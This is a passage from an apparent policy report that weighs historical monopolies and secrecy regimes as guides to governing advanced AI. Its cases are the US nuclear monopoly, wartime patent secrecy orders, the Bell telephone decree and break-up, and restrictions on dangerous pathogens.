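Engineering was one obstacle to nuclear power. The wartime reactors ran at low temperatures and discarded their heat, which at Hanford went into the Columbia River. A power reactor had to run much hotter, and the commission identified materials as a central difficulty because they had to survive heat, corrosion and intense radiation without absorbing too many of the neutrons that sustain the reaction. In 1948 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought fairly practical reactors for special purposes might exist within a decade. They did not expect nuclear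 fuel to replace a considerable part of the world's power supply in less than 20 years. That forecast held up well, since nuclear plants produced only about 1 per cent of American electricity in 1968.

Competition from coal was another obstacle. The same advisers expected a nuclear plant to cost substantially more to build than a coal plant of similar capacity, however cheap its fuel. On unfavourable assumptions about uranium supplies and fuel technology, nuclear power would compete only where coal was expensive to transport or where the small bulk of nuclear fuel mattered. Fuel bulk mattered in submarines, and Touran (2019), a nuclear engineer, notes that nuclear power had no competition underwater. Britain feared a coal shortage, so it had more reason than the United States to develop nuclear power quickly.

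The years after 1954 provide the best evidence that cost held back commercial reactors more than the law did. Companies could now own reactors, but the government still had to subsidise most early projects, and in 1957 Congress limited what owners would have to pay after an accident. The industry generally treated the December 1963 order for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey as the first purely commercial one. It came nine years after the law changed, which was longer than the monopoly had lasted.

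The effects of military priorities are harder to separate from those of the monopoly. In 1947 the production of nuclear materials and weapons took about 80 per cent of the commission's operating budget, and Buck judges that military work took most of its time for two decades. Because the commission controlled the whole field, its priorities applied to everyone working in it. But private reactor builders would have needed uranium, which was scarce, and a government fighting the Cold War would hardly have let them outbid its weapons plants. Buck dates the change to 1954, when the country had enough uranium for its military needs and could promote peaceful uses.

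The monopoly therefore probably delayed private nuclear power by a few years at most and did little harm to the economy, because the early plants would have struggled to compete with coal. It may have done more lasting damage by influencing which reactor design the industry chose. The pressurised-water reactor that the navy developed for submarines later became the most common type in American power stations. Independent companies might have found a cheaper design, or they might have spent a lot of money and settled on the same one.

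### Secrecy and science

By the end of 1947 the commission's libraries held 18,000 classified research reports. Each laboratory received the categories of report it needed for its own programme, a practice known as compartmentalisation. This limits what a single spy can steal, but also keeps a chemist from learning that a metallurgist elsewhere has already solved the same problem. The commission tried to reduce this drawback by circulating secret summaries to all its laboratories.

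Outsiders depended on declassification to see secret research. In 1947 the commission received about 1,200 documents for review, and its reviewers recommended releasing over 1,000 after changes and deletions. This high rate covers only the documents that somebody had submitted. The loss to science is hard to estimate, because people who could have used a secret report usually did not know it existed.

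Most universities, however, could not afford reactors and large particle accelerators, so the commission paid for them at national laboratories and let academics share them. Fifty-two universities and research institutions took part in the three national laboratories then operating, near Chicago, at Oak Ridge and on Long Island. In the autumn of 1947, 198 students registered for courses at Oak Ridge. Scientists could publish much of the basic research, although work on reactors and bomb materials stayed secret.

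The commission helped outside scientists most by supplying radioisotopes, which are radioactive forms of ordinary elements. A biologist can feed an animal radioactive carbon, for example, and follow it through the body with a detector. Before the war, scientists made radioisotopes in cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles), which produced only tiny amounts at great expense. The wartime research reactor at Oak Ridge could produce far more, and it began supplying outside researchers in August 1946.

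Shipments had passed 100 a month by July 1947 and averaged about 800 a month in the eleven months to May 1953. By then the total was 36,539. Even if that total includes all 6,619 shipments to the commission's own sites, outsiders had received about 30,000. The commission counted 1,623 American users.

| Users of radioisotopes in the United States, August 1946 to May 1953 | Number |
|---|---|
| Industrial firms | 690 |
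| Hospitals, other medical institutions and physicians | 518 |
| Colleges and universities | 186 |
| Federal and state laboratories | 184 |
| Foundations, institutes and others | 45 |

Applicants had to describe their intended use and meet safety standards, and the commission could recall material from anyone who broke the rules. Early recipients also had to publish their results, so the monopoly increased disclosure for this work. The arrangement resembles structured access to an AI model, but the risk of misuse differs. Radioactive iodine could not be used to build a nuclear bomb, while AI answers that help a vaccine researcher might also help someone make a pathogen.

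The government could run the radioisotope programme because it owned a reactor, but it could have supplied the isotopes just as cheaply while letting private reactors make them too. The ban on private reactors helped the national laboratories only if Congress would otherwise have refused to fund them, which seems unlikely given how much it was spending on weapons.

### Screening the people

The consultants behind the international plan had hoped that ownership would reduce the need for inspectors, but in the United States much of the policing shifted to the monopoly's own operations. By the end of 1947 the commission had 3,100 guards and was making an inventory of more than 450,000 technical reports. Its contractors also had to accept frequent inspections.

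The most intrusive part was the screening of staff. Every commission employee, and every contractor's employee who needed restricted data, had to undergo an investigation of "character, associations, and loyalty". The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) completed more than 40,000 of these in the first year. From 1947 to 1952 the commission asked the FBI, and later also the Civil Service Commission, to investigate about 397,000 people. This total exceeds the 146,300 people who worked in the programme at the end of 1952 because it includes applicants and people who had left.

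Investigators found enough to question the eligibility of about 4,000 people, or 1 per cent of those investigated. Slightly more than half of those cases never reached a decision, for example because the employer dropped the applicant. The number of people turned away must be higher than these figures show, since employers also rejected applicants they thought unreliable without asking for an investigation. The figures also exclude scientists who never applied because they did not want the FBI asking their neighbours about their politics.

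From April 1948, employees under suspicion could have a hearing and bring a lawyer, and in 1950 the commission extended these rights to applicants. The commission told the accused the reasons for suspicion only in as much detail as it thought security allowed.

The most famous hearing was Oppenheimer's. He had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb. The commission knew of his past links with communists when it confirmed his clearance in 1947. In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for that bomb as a commissioner, became chairman in 1953, and that December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. The charges covered his links with communists, his false statements to security officers and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb.

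A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. All three members found Oppenheimer loyal, but two voted against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed with the majority by four votes to one on 29 June, a day before his consulting contract was due to end. It based its decision on his character and associations, not on his advice about the bomb. During the case, the FBI tapped his telephone and passed on information about his talks with his lawyers. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

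Secrecy caused more of this than public ownership did. Private companies making plutonium under licence would also have needed cleared staff, and clearances continued after 1954. But the monopoly made losing a clearance more serious, because a nuclear engineer whom the commission rejected could not go to a competitor. It also let the agency that received unwelcome advice end the adviser's access to the whole field. Oppenheimer kept his post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but less famous people had fewer alternatives.

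### How long the United States was alone

Congress could restrict Americans' access to nuclear technology, but it could not stop other governments from developing their own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, three years after the 1946 act and a little over four years after the first American test in July 1945. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency had still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

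Espionage helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb sooner, by one to two years according to most estimates. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it. Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, also passed on secrets. The 1946 act came too late to stop either man, but stricter ownership laws probably would not have helped, because both had worked inside a tightly guarded military project. Soviet scientists could also have built a bomb without spies, once Hiroshima had shown that it was possible.

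Britain had been a partner in the wartime project, but the 1946 act cut it off from most American nuclear information. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, partly because it could no longer count on American help, and tested one in October 1952.

The United States expanded its nuclear arsenal quickly even when it had no nuclear rival. Its stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, and the commission tested new designs in the Pacific in 1948. The pace increased further after the Soviet test. Truman ordered faster work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in 1952. A government that expects to lose its monopoly may feel nearly as much pressure to hurry as one in an open race.

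The ban on private reactors outlasted the American monopoly on the bomb by five years. During that time, the ban could still keep plutonium away from private groups, which had some value. But it also kept reactor technology from American power companies while Soviet and British engineers were developing it themselves.

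## Secret patents in the Second World War

The nuclear monopoly combined secrecy with government ownership of the factories, which makes it hard to tell what the secrecy alone did. A wartime patent programme gives a cleaner test. Between 1940 and 1945 the US Patent Office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications, and it released nearly all of them together when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross used that release to estimate the secrecy's effects. He concludes in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2023) that it held back later invention and seems to have kept the technology out of public view. The full estimates are in Gross (2022), the manuscript that *Management Science* accepted.

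### How an invention became secret

Congress passed the law on 1 July 1940, seventeen months before the United States entered the war. It let the Commissioner of Patents withhold a patent and forbid disclosure if publication might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Patent examiners forwarded applications that seemed relevant to defence. Reviewers from the armed forces and three wartime agencies read them, and a single recommendation for secrecy was enough for the Commissioner to impose it.

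The applicant then got a standard letter saying that the invention was now secret, that the office would not grant a patent while the order lasted, and that telling anyone about the invention without permission was a crime. From 1941 the penalty was up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Applicants could not appeal, but they could offer the invention to the government and sue for payment later. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, counts more than 5,000 such offers. Only a handful of these inventors claimed compensation, and most of those got nothing.

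Secrecy orders covered roughly one in 25 patent filings during the war, but a much larger share in some fields. In the peak year for each field, they covered 61 per cent of the radar applications that eventually became patents, 62 per cent of those for synthetic resins and rubber, and 71 per cent of those in cryptography.

On 30 August 1945 a new commissioner met the agencies and cancelled the outstanding orders, effective 30 November, except where an agency asked for an exemption. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross excludes the patents of the wartime bomb project, which stayed secret much longer.

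### Why the common release date matters

Reviewers chose important inventions for secrecy. The secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as the typical patent from the same field and year, so a direct comparison would make secrecy appear to increase follow-on innovation.

Gross gets around this problem by using the common release date. An application from the autumn of 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Gross measures how the citation gap between secret and open patents in the same field and filing year changed from the 1940 applications to the 1945 ones. This is a form of difference-in-differences in which all the patents in the restricted group are restricted, but for different lengths of time. If secrecy does harm, secret patents should do better relative to open ones the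 later they were filed.

They might also do better because reviewers became choosier. The share of reviewed applications that were made secret rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. Reviewers may have relaxed their standards, which would hide part of the effect, or examiners may have been forwarding only the stronger candidates, which could exaggerate it. Gross has a good check on the second possibility in the 13,131 patents that reviewers considered but did not make secret. If examiners had been forwarding better inventions, these patents should have gained citations too, but they did not.

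### Fewer inventions built on the secret ones

Across all patents, Gross finds no detectable effect of secrecy on whether anyone later cited them. An effect appears only for owners who had no contract with the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that paid for most wartime research outside the military's own laboratories. The last column below compares these owners' secret patents with their patents that reviewers let through.

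| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent because of secrecy (all owners) | Gap in the chance of ever being cited (owners without research contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

The gap in the share of patents cited at least once changed by 12.9 percentage points between 1940 and 1945, with a 95 per cent range of about 4 to 22. This is a relative effect of roughly 15 per cent, since 86 per cent of patents in this group received at least one citation. The effect on the number of citations appears larger but is less certain. Gross writes that secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940, but the underlying table gives 1.77, with a range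 of roughly 1.3 to 2.4.

This result deserves some suspicion because it appears only after splitting the sample. But there was a reason to treat contractors separately, since they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers and other reliable people. Contractors also owned 60 to 80 per cent of the secret patents in most years, so the measured loss applies to a minority of the secret inventions.

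Most of the loss was temporary. Patents with short secrecy were 23 percentage points more likely than those with long secrecy to be cited by an invention filed three years later, and 19 points more likely to be cited by one filed four years later. From five years on, the difference was too small to detect. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually caught up, but some of the work they would have done in the early years never appeared.

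Citations are an imperfect measure of how ideas spread. The Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, and examiners chose most of them, so they show which inventions were similar, but not who learned from whom. As a check, Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from patents kept secret longer also spread less, but the sample is small and the estimates are rough.

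### Companies that left the affected fields

Secrecy orders also made their recipients less likely to patent in the same field after the war. For each patent owner, Gross calculated what share of its wartime applications in each field received secrecy orders, and compared its patenting in that field before and after the war. Going from a share of zero to 100 per cent lowered the chance of filing any patent in the field by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 17 points.

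Few large companies had all their applications made secret, so a more typical comparison is between an owner with half its applications secret and one with a tenth. The first would have been about 12 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in the early 1950s. Owners with fewer than 20 patents before the war reacted much more strongly, while research contractors showed no detectable reaction.

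These figures may be somewhat too high. An owner who filed one wartime application and had it made secret counts as 100 per cent affected, and owners who file that rarely often stop anyway. Comparing owners with their own pre-war record removes only part of this problem. It is also unclear whether the affected owners stopped inventing or just stopped applying for patents. Gross leans towards less research, arguing that large companies would have reacted more if owners had only switched to trade secrets.

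Secrecy did not obviously slow whole fields. Patenting grew faster in the fields with the most secrecy orders than in unaffected fields before, during and after the war. Other companies may have replaced the ones that left, or these fields might have grown even faster without secrecy. There is no good comparison group to settle the question.

In the 2019 version of the study, Gross instead found that newcomers' share of patents in the most affected fields fell by nearly 10 per cent after the war and took almost a decade to recover. Gross also estimated that a patent filed in 1945 reached its median citation two years sooner than one filed in 1940. The later manuscript omits both results and adds the evidence on companies changing fields, so the claim that secrecy kept newcomers out now has weaker support.

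### What stayed off the market and out of print

To test commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that were new to patent titles during the war. Secret patents had introduced 45 of them.

| Catalogue | Terms from secret patents (of 45) | Other new terms (of 527) |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2 | 40 |
| 1944 | 0 | 50 |
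| 1946 | 1 | 59 |
| 1949 | 3 | 61 |
| 1955–56 | 6 | 81 |

If the 45 terms had appeared at the same rate as other terms, about four would have been in the 1944 catalogue and five in the 1946 one. The shortfall is about 9 percentage points in both years and is no longer statistically detectable by 1949. The sample is small and comes from one company, which might have sold a secret product to the military without advertising it. But the timing fits what the orders required, since a company can hardly sell a new chemical without disclosing that it exists.

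For the last outcome, Gross measured how often words from the titles of wartime patents appeared in the millions of books Google has scanned. Before 1945, use of words from secret patents followed the same trend as use of other new words. Then it jumped by about 0.4 occurrences per million words more than use of the others (95 per cent range roughly 0.04 to 0.8). Use of words from the patents that reviewers let through did not jump. The full text of later patents shows a similar pattern.

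This is reasonable evidence that the secret technology stayed out of print, but the orders were only one reason, since the government was also classifying its own research. Some of the words were "radar" and "penicillin", and books about both would have multiplied after 1945 anyway because the war had made them famous. Library books also cannot show what other governments knew, such as what the Soviet Union learned from Klaus Fuchs's reports on the plutonium bomb.

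The apparent success of the secrecy orders and the harm they did probably have the same cause. It is hard to hide an invention from foreign engineers without also hiding it from some American engineers who might have improved it. Nobody has measured the military value of what the orders hid, so the study cannot show whether the secrecy was worth the harm.

### How far the result applies to exclusive control

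A wartime secrecy order barred a company from publishing or patenting its invention, but the company could keep working on it and use it internally if nobody outside found out. A competitor that independently invented the same thing could also build it, at least until it applied for a patent and received an order of its own. Giving one body the sole right to build or hold advanced AI would remove these freedoms too. Gross's estimates therefore leave out much of the loss of use and most of the loss of competition that exclusive control would cause.

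On the other hand, leading AI companies already keep their model weights and many of their methods private. The wartime applicants had chosen to publish in return for a patent, so a secrecy order stopped a disclosure they had planned. A secrecy rule for AI would prevent less disclosure. Patents also matter less to a company that earns its money by selling access to a model. The lack of patent rights may explain much of why wartime companies changed fields, so that evidence is a poor guide to AI. The citation results depend more on disclosure and are probably more relevant.

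The research contractors could share secret inventions with trusted partners, and their patents show no measurable loss of follow-on work. An AI authority might avoid some of that loss by letting many vetted researchers see its methods. But the contractors also had government money and a guaranteed customer, and Gross cannot separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of sharing.

At the August 1945 meeting, some officials who ran the programme had doubts about continuing it in peacetime because they worried that secrecy would drive inventions underground and slow technical progress. They also pointed out that civilian users find the "bugs" in equipment such as radio and radar before the armed forces need it. Outside users of AI models also regularly find faults that the developer missed.

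### Secrecy orders today

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which added a right of appeal and limited each secrecy order to one year, though agencies can renew an order as often as they like. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* includes the office's figures.

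| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

For fiscal 2025 there is only an unofficial total of 6,543, from *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law.

New orders increased almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024 but are still rare by wartime standards. The Patent Office's director told Congress that it received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025, 2 per cent more than the year before (Squires, 2026). The 356 orders of 2024 therefore come to about one for every 1,300 applications. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a figure of about 50 orders a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024.

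Many of the new orders are also milder than the wartime ones. In 2024, 145 were export-control orders, which, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, allow disclosure for legitimate business purposes. None of that year's orders were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 in 2023.

The one-year limit has done little to end old orders. Agencies lifted only 40 orders in 2024, a year that began with 6,155 in force. The wartime commissioner released thousands of inventions with a single order, but the end of the war gave him a reason to do so.

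## The Bell telephone monopoly and the opening of its patents

In January 1956 the US government settled a lawsuit against the Bell System, the private company that ran most of the country's telephones, and the settlement made 7,820 Bell patents free for others to use. Unlike the inventions kept under wartime secrecy orders, Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement mainly changed who could use them. Its effects therefore roughly measure what is lost when people can read about an invention but can't use it. In 1984 the government broke up the company itself, which provides a test of what is lost without competition.

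### A private monopoly with public protection

Bell's parent company, American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its local companies bought their equipment from a sister company, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. Bell Laboratories (Bell Labs) did the research. Regulators set telephone charges to let Bell earn a reasonable return on its investments.

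In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and to split Western Electric into three competing companies. The department accused Bell of shutting out other equipment makers, partly by refusing to license patents to them. The Department of Defense took Bell's side, because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and on Bell to run the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. After the 1952 election, the new attorney general invited Bell to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury", and Bell offered to license its patents.

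The resulting consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces) let Bell keep Western Electric but barred it from almost every business except telecommunications. Bell had to license all its existing patents for free to anyone who asked, except three large electrical companies that already exchanged patents with it. It could charge reasonable royalties on later patents. Bell also had to supply American licensees with manufacturing drawings and specifications for a reasonable fee, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981).

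The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting called the judgment "sweeping". In 1959 a congressional subcommittee called it "devoid of merit", because Western Electric was still the Bell companies' exclusive supplier.

### Who used the free patents

Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They took Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began, and matched them with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

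From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate. From 1955 to 1960, every 100 Bell patents received about 13.5 citations a year. The other group's record implies they would have received 11.5 without the decree, so the increase was 17 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 28 per cent. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

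The increase started a year before the decree, which looks odd, but some companies may have begun work early because Bell had offered the licences in 1954. The timing may not matter much, since the gap opens in 1956 in the published version of the study, which the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) summarises.

Selection is less of a problem here than it was with the wartime secrecy orders. About 58 per cent of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications, and the decree covered them only because Bell owned them. Four large companies already had access to Bell's patents through exchange agreements, so the decree gave them nothing new. Their citations to Bell patents did not increase, as they probably would have if Bell's fields had simply become more promising.

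Young, small companies and independent inventors produced about 70 per cent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 per cent of the sales price and preferred to exchange patents, which was difficult for newcomers with few to offer. The pattern fits the idea that patents hold back later inventors when bargaining fails.

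Bell already licensed many of its patents, so the 17 per cent measures a change from paid, negotiated licences to free, automatic ones. It probably understates the harm from a complete refusal to license. The effect also varies between technologies. Watzinger and colleagues cite one study that found no effect of gene patents on later research, and another in which citations rose by 50 per cent after courts struck down disputed patents.

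The transistor's history suggests that the price of a licence matters less than its terms and the technical help that comes with it. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. With the lawsuit pending, Bell didn't want to draw attention to its market power, so in 1952 it offered licences to everyone on standard terms. That April it also held a nine-day symposium for more than 100 people from 40 companies, and 30 companies then paid $25,000 each as an advance on royalties. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) finds that use of transistor technology spread dramatically after the licensing and teaching began, and that a later cut in royalties made no further difference. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry "really get started".

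Free licensing did little to discourage Bell's own research. Bell built on its old patents slightly less often, but the drop was less than a third of the increase among other companies. Bell still had good reasons to do research, since it could charge for new patents and earn its regulated return. A decree that also made all future patents free might have done more harm.

### Why licences did less for telephone equipment

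Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to Bell's control of the customers. A company could now copy a Bell telephone legally, but Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture without a market was "rather a useless thing".

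The explanation is plausible, but the numbers behind it are less clear than they first appear. The table shows how many times per year young, small companies and independent inventors cited Bell patents, per 100 patents, calculated from the estimates in the 2017 paper.

| Field of the later invention | Expected without the decree | Extra after the decree | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone equipment | 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% |
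| Everything else | 3.5 | 1.1 | 31% |

The two increases are about the same in percentage terms. The increase for telephone equipment is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the study cannot rule out a substantial effect either. It does show that small companies produced few telephone inventions with or without the decree, as one would expect if Bell was shutting them out. In the published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) still conclude that innovation increased only outside telecommunications.

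### The break-up of 1984

Between 1968 and 1975, regulators gradually gave customers the right to connect equipment from other manufacturers to the telephone network. But in 1982 the Bell System still bought 92 per cent of its equipment from Western Electric.

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had to connect all long-distance carriers on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment themselves, so they had no reason to favour Western Electric. Its share of their purchases fell to 58 per cent by 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

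Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in technologies where Bell was active before 1974 with patenting in closely related technologies where it was not. The two groups followed similar trends until the settlement. From 1982 to 1990, American inventors filed 19 per cent more patents a year in Bell's technologies than the comparison implies they would have without the break-up (95 per cent range 7 to 31). Other telecommunications companies also spent more on research, which makes it less likely that the increase came only from patenting more of the same work.

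The break-up also seems to have led inventors to try more approaches. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent in a given year rose 7 per cent relative to the comparison group. This is some of the best evidence that a monopoly can leave designs untried.

The study's main weakness is that digital technology and fibre optics were changing telecommunications around the time of the break-up in the 1980s, so Bell's fields might have grown faster than their neighbours anyway. Removing software and data patents, which changes in the law may have encouraged, lowers the estimate only to 16 per cent. But no comparison of this kind can fully separate the effect of the break-up from that of these new technologies.

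Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than Bell would have filed without the break-up, a drop equal to 24 per cent of Bell's earlier average. But they estimate that the number of highly cited patents was about 16 higher. Both estimates rely on a hypothetical Bell constructed from other companies' records. For highly cited patents, it is 30 per cent General Motors and 23 per cent DuPont, a shaky stand-in for a telephone company.

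### Schumpeter, Arrow and Bell Labs

Bell Labs is the best evidence that a monopoly can also help innovation. It produced the transistor, the solar cell, information theory and the Unix operating system while it was part of one. In 1950 it employed about 1 per cent of the scientists and engineers in the United States. A small manufacturer could hardly have paid for research into the physics of solids without knowing what would come of it. Bell could, because it was so large that some part of the company would probably find a use for the results.

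The economist Joseph Schumpeter defended large companies of this kind in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that a company with some protection from competitors can fund research from its profits and take risks that would ruin a smaller one. In a fiercely competitive market, companies have less money to spare, and imitators may take most of the reward.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, agreed with part of this. Insurance against the failure of a research project would weaken the inventor's incentive to succeed, so companies have to bear the risk themselves. A large corporation with many small projects can insure itself. But he also argued that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a competitive firm, because the invention would partly replace profit the monopolist already earns.

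Suppose a telephone costs $60 to make. Nobody will pay $100 for one, but every $1 off that price sells one more telephone. A monopolist does best by charging $80, which sells 20 telephones for a profit of $400. If an invention cuts the cost to $40, the monopolist will charge $70, sell 30 and make a profit of $900, so the invention is worth $500 to it.

In a competitive market the price is $60 and nobody makes a profit. An inventor who patents the cheaper method can charge just under $60, sell about 40 telephones and earn about $800. If the research costs $600, it is worth doing for this inventor but not for the monopolist.

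The result depends on the monopolist being safe from competition. If a newcomer might patent the method first and take the whole market, the monopolist would compare earning $900 with earning nothing, which would give it more reason to invest than the newcomer. The example also concerns a cheaper way of making the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* models the introduction of a new product and finds that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive than a newcomer if the new product is better than the old one. This is because the monopolist can set both prices, while a newcomer has to compete with the seller of the old product.

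Bell was about as safe from competition as a private company can be, and at least one episode fits Arrow's argument. Clarence Hickman developed an answering machine at Bell Labs in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they expected customers who feared being recorded to make fewer calls. In the same year, a federal investigation reported that Bell was using fewer than half of the 9,255 patents it owned or controlled.

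Schumpeter therefore seems right about how Bell paid for its discoveries, and Arrow about why some of them took so long to reach customers. The transistor did spread quickly, though partly because the government was suing AT&T. But the break-up may have reduced basic science by more than Watzinger and Schnitzer could measure, since their study stops in 1990. AT&T spun off most of Bell Labs in 1996, and a later owner largely abandoned basic physics research there in 2008.

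### What a duty to license can repair

An authority that had to license its technology would probably hold back less follow-on innovation than one that kept it closed, but how much less would depend on what else it controlled. Bell's free patents were most useful to companies that could build and sell a product without Bell's cooperation. If an AI authority licensed its methods but also rationed compute or had to approve every product, its licensees would still depend on it, much as Bell's competitors in telephone equipment depended on Bell.

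Vetting applicants is a harder problem. The 1956 decree worked well for newcomers because they didn't have to persuade Bell of anything, whereas a safety authority would want to examine its applicants. Small, unfamiliar companies did the most with Bell's patents, and similar companies would be the hardest to examine. The authority could preserve some of the decree's benefit by publishing standard conditions and offering technical help, as Bell did with the transistor. But if it had to accept every applicant, it could not keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it.

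Licensing a model's weights would also give away more than a patent licence does, because a company licensed to make transistors still had to learn how to make them. The authority would no longer be the only holder of the model. Structured access would avoid this, but outsiders would have less freedom to modify the technology than Bell's licensees had.

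## Restricted access to dangerous pathogens in the United States

Many laboratories in the United States are allowed to keep anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus, but the federal government must first approve the laboratory and each person who will handle them. These rules are more selective than the requirement that Bell license its patents to nearly anyone who asked. Congress tightened the pathogen rules in 2001 and 2002. Research on the listed pathogens grew afterwards, although each paper cost much more. It is hard to tell how much of the increase in cost came from the rules, and even harder to tell how many attacks they prevented.

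### How the rules work

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier of laboratory cultures. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. Police found the unopened vials in his car, but no law had forbidden him to buy them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before they shipped or received any on a government list. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts the case and these changes.

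A laboratory that already had a listed pathogen and never sent it anywhere did not have to register. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) which laboratories had the strain in the letters, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete because of this gap in the registration rules.

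The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups from possessing listed pathogens, including people with a serious criminal conviction, users of illegal drugs, anyone ever committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the State Department says support terrorism. It also made possessing a biological agent without a peaceful justification punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required laboratories to register if they merely possessed a listed pathogen, and let the government inspect them.

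The CDC and the Department of Agriculture enforce these laws through the Federal Select Agent Program. A "select agent" is a pathogen or toxin on the list. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) reproduces a version with 63 entries, including smallpox virus, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and several crop diseases. Fifteen are in Tier 1, a category for the agents that could do the most damage if misused.

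A registered laboratory must keep a detailed inventory, write a security plan and appoint an official responsible for compliance. Its staff need a legitimate reason for access and must pass an FBI records check, which is much less extensive than the investigations nuclear scientists faced in the 1940s. For Tier 1 agents, laboratories also need three physical barriers, and staff must report changes in their own or their colleagues' behaviour that might make someone unsuitable.

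According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval for access at the end of 2024. Inspectors made 196 visits that year. The programme refused access to 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country illegally, and it did not suspend or revoke any registration.

### What happened to anthrax and Ebola research

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared the scientific literature on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus before and after 2002. It used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list of restricted pathogens, as a control.

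| Measure | Change after 2002 |
|---|---|
| Papers published per year | Rose |
| Number of researchers publishing | Rose |
| New authors entering the field | Rose |
| Collaboration between organisations | Rose for both pathogens |
| American papers with foreign co-authors, Ebola | Rose |
| American papers with foreign co-authors, anthrax | Fell in work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria |
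| Turnover of authors | Rose, but not for *Klebsiella* |
| Papers per million dollars of research funding | Fell sharply |

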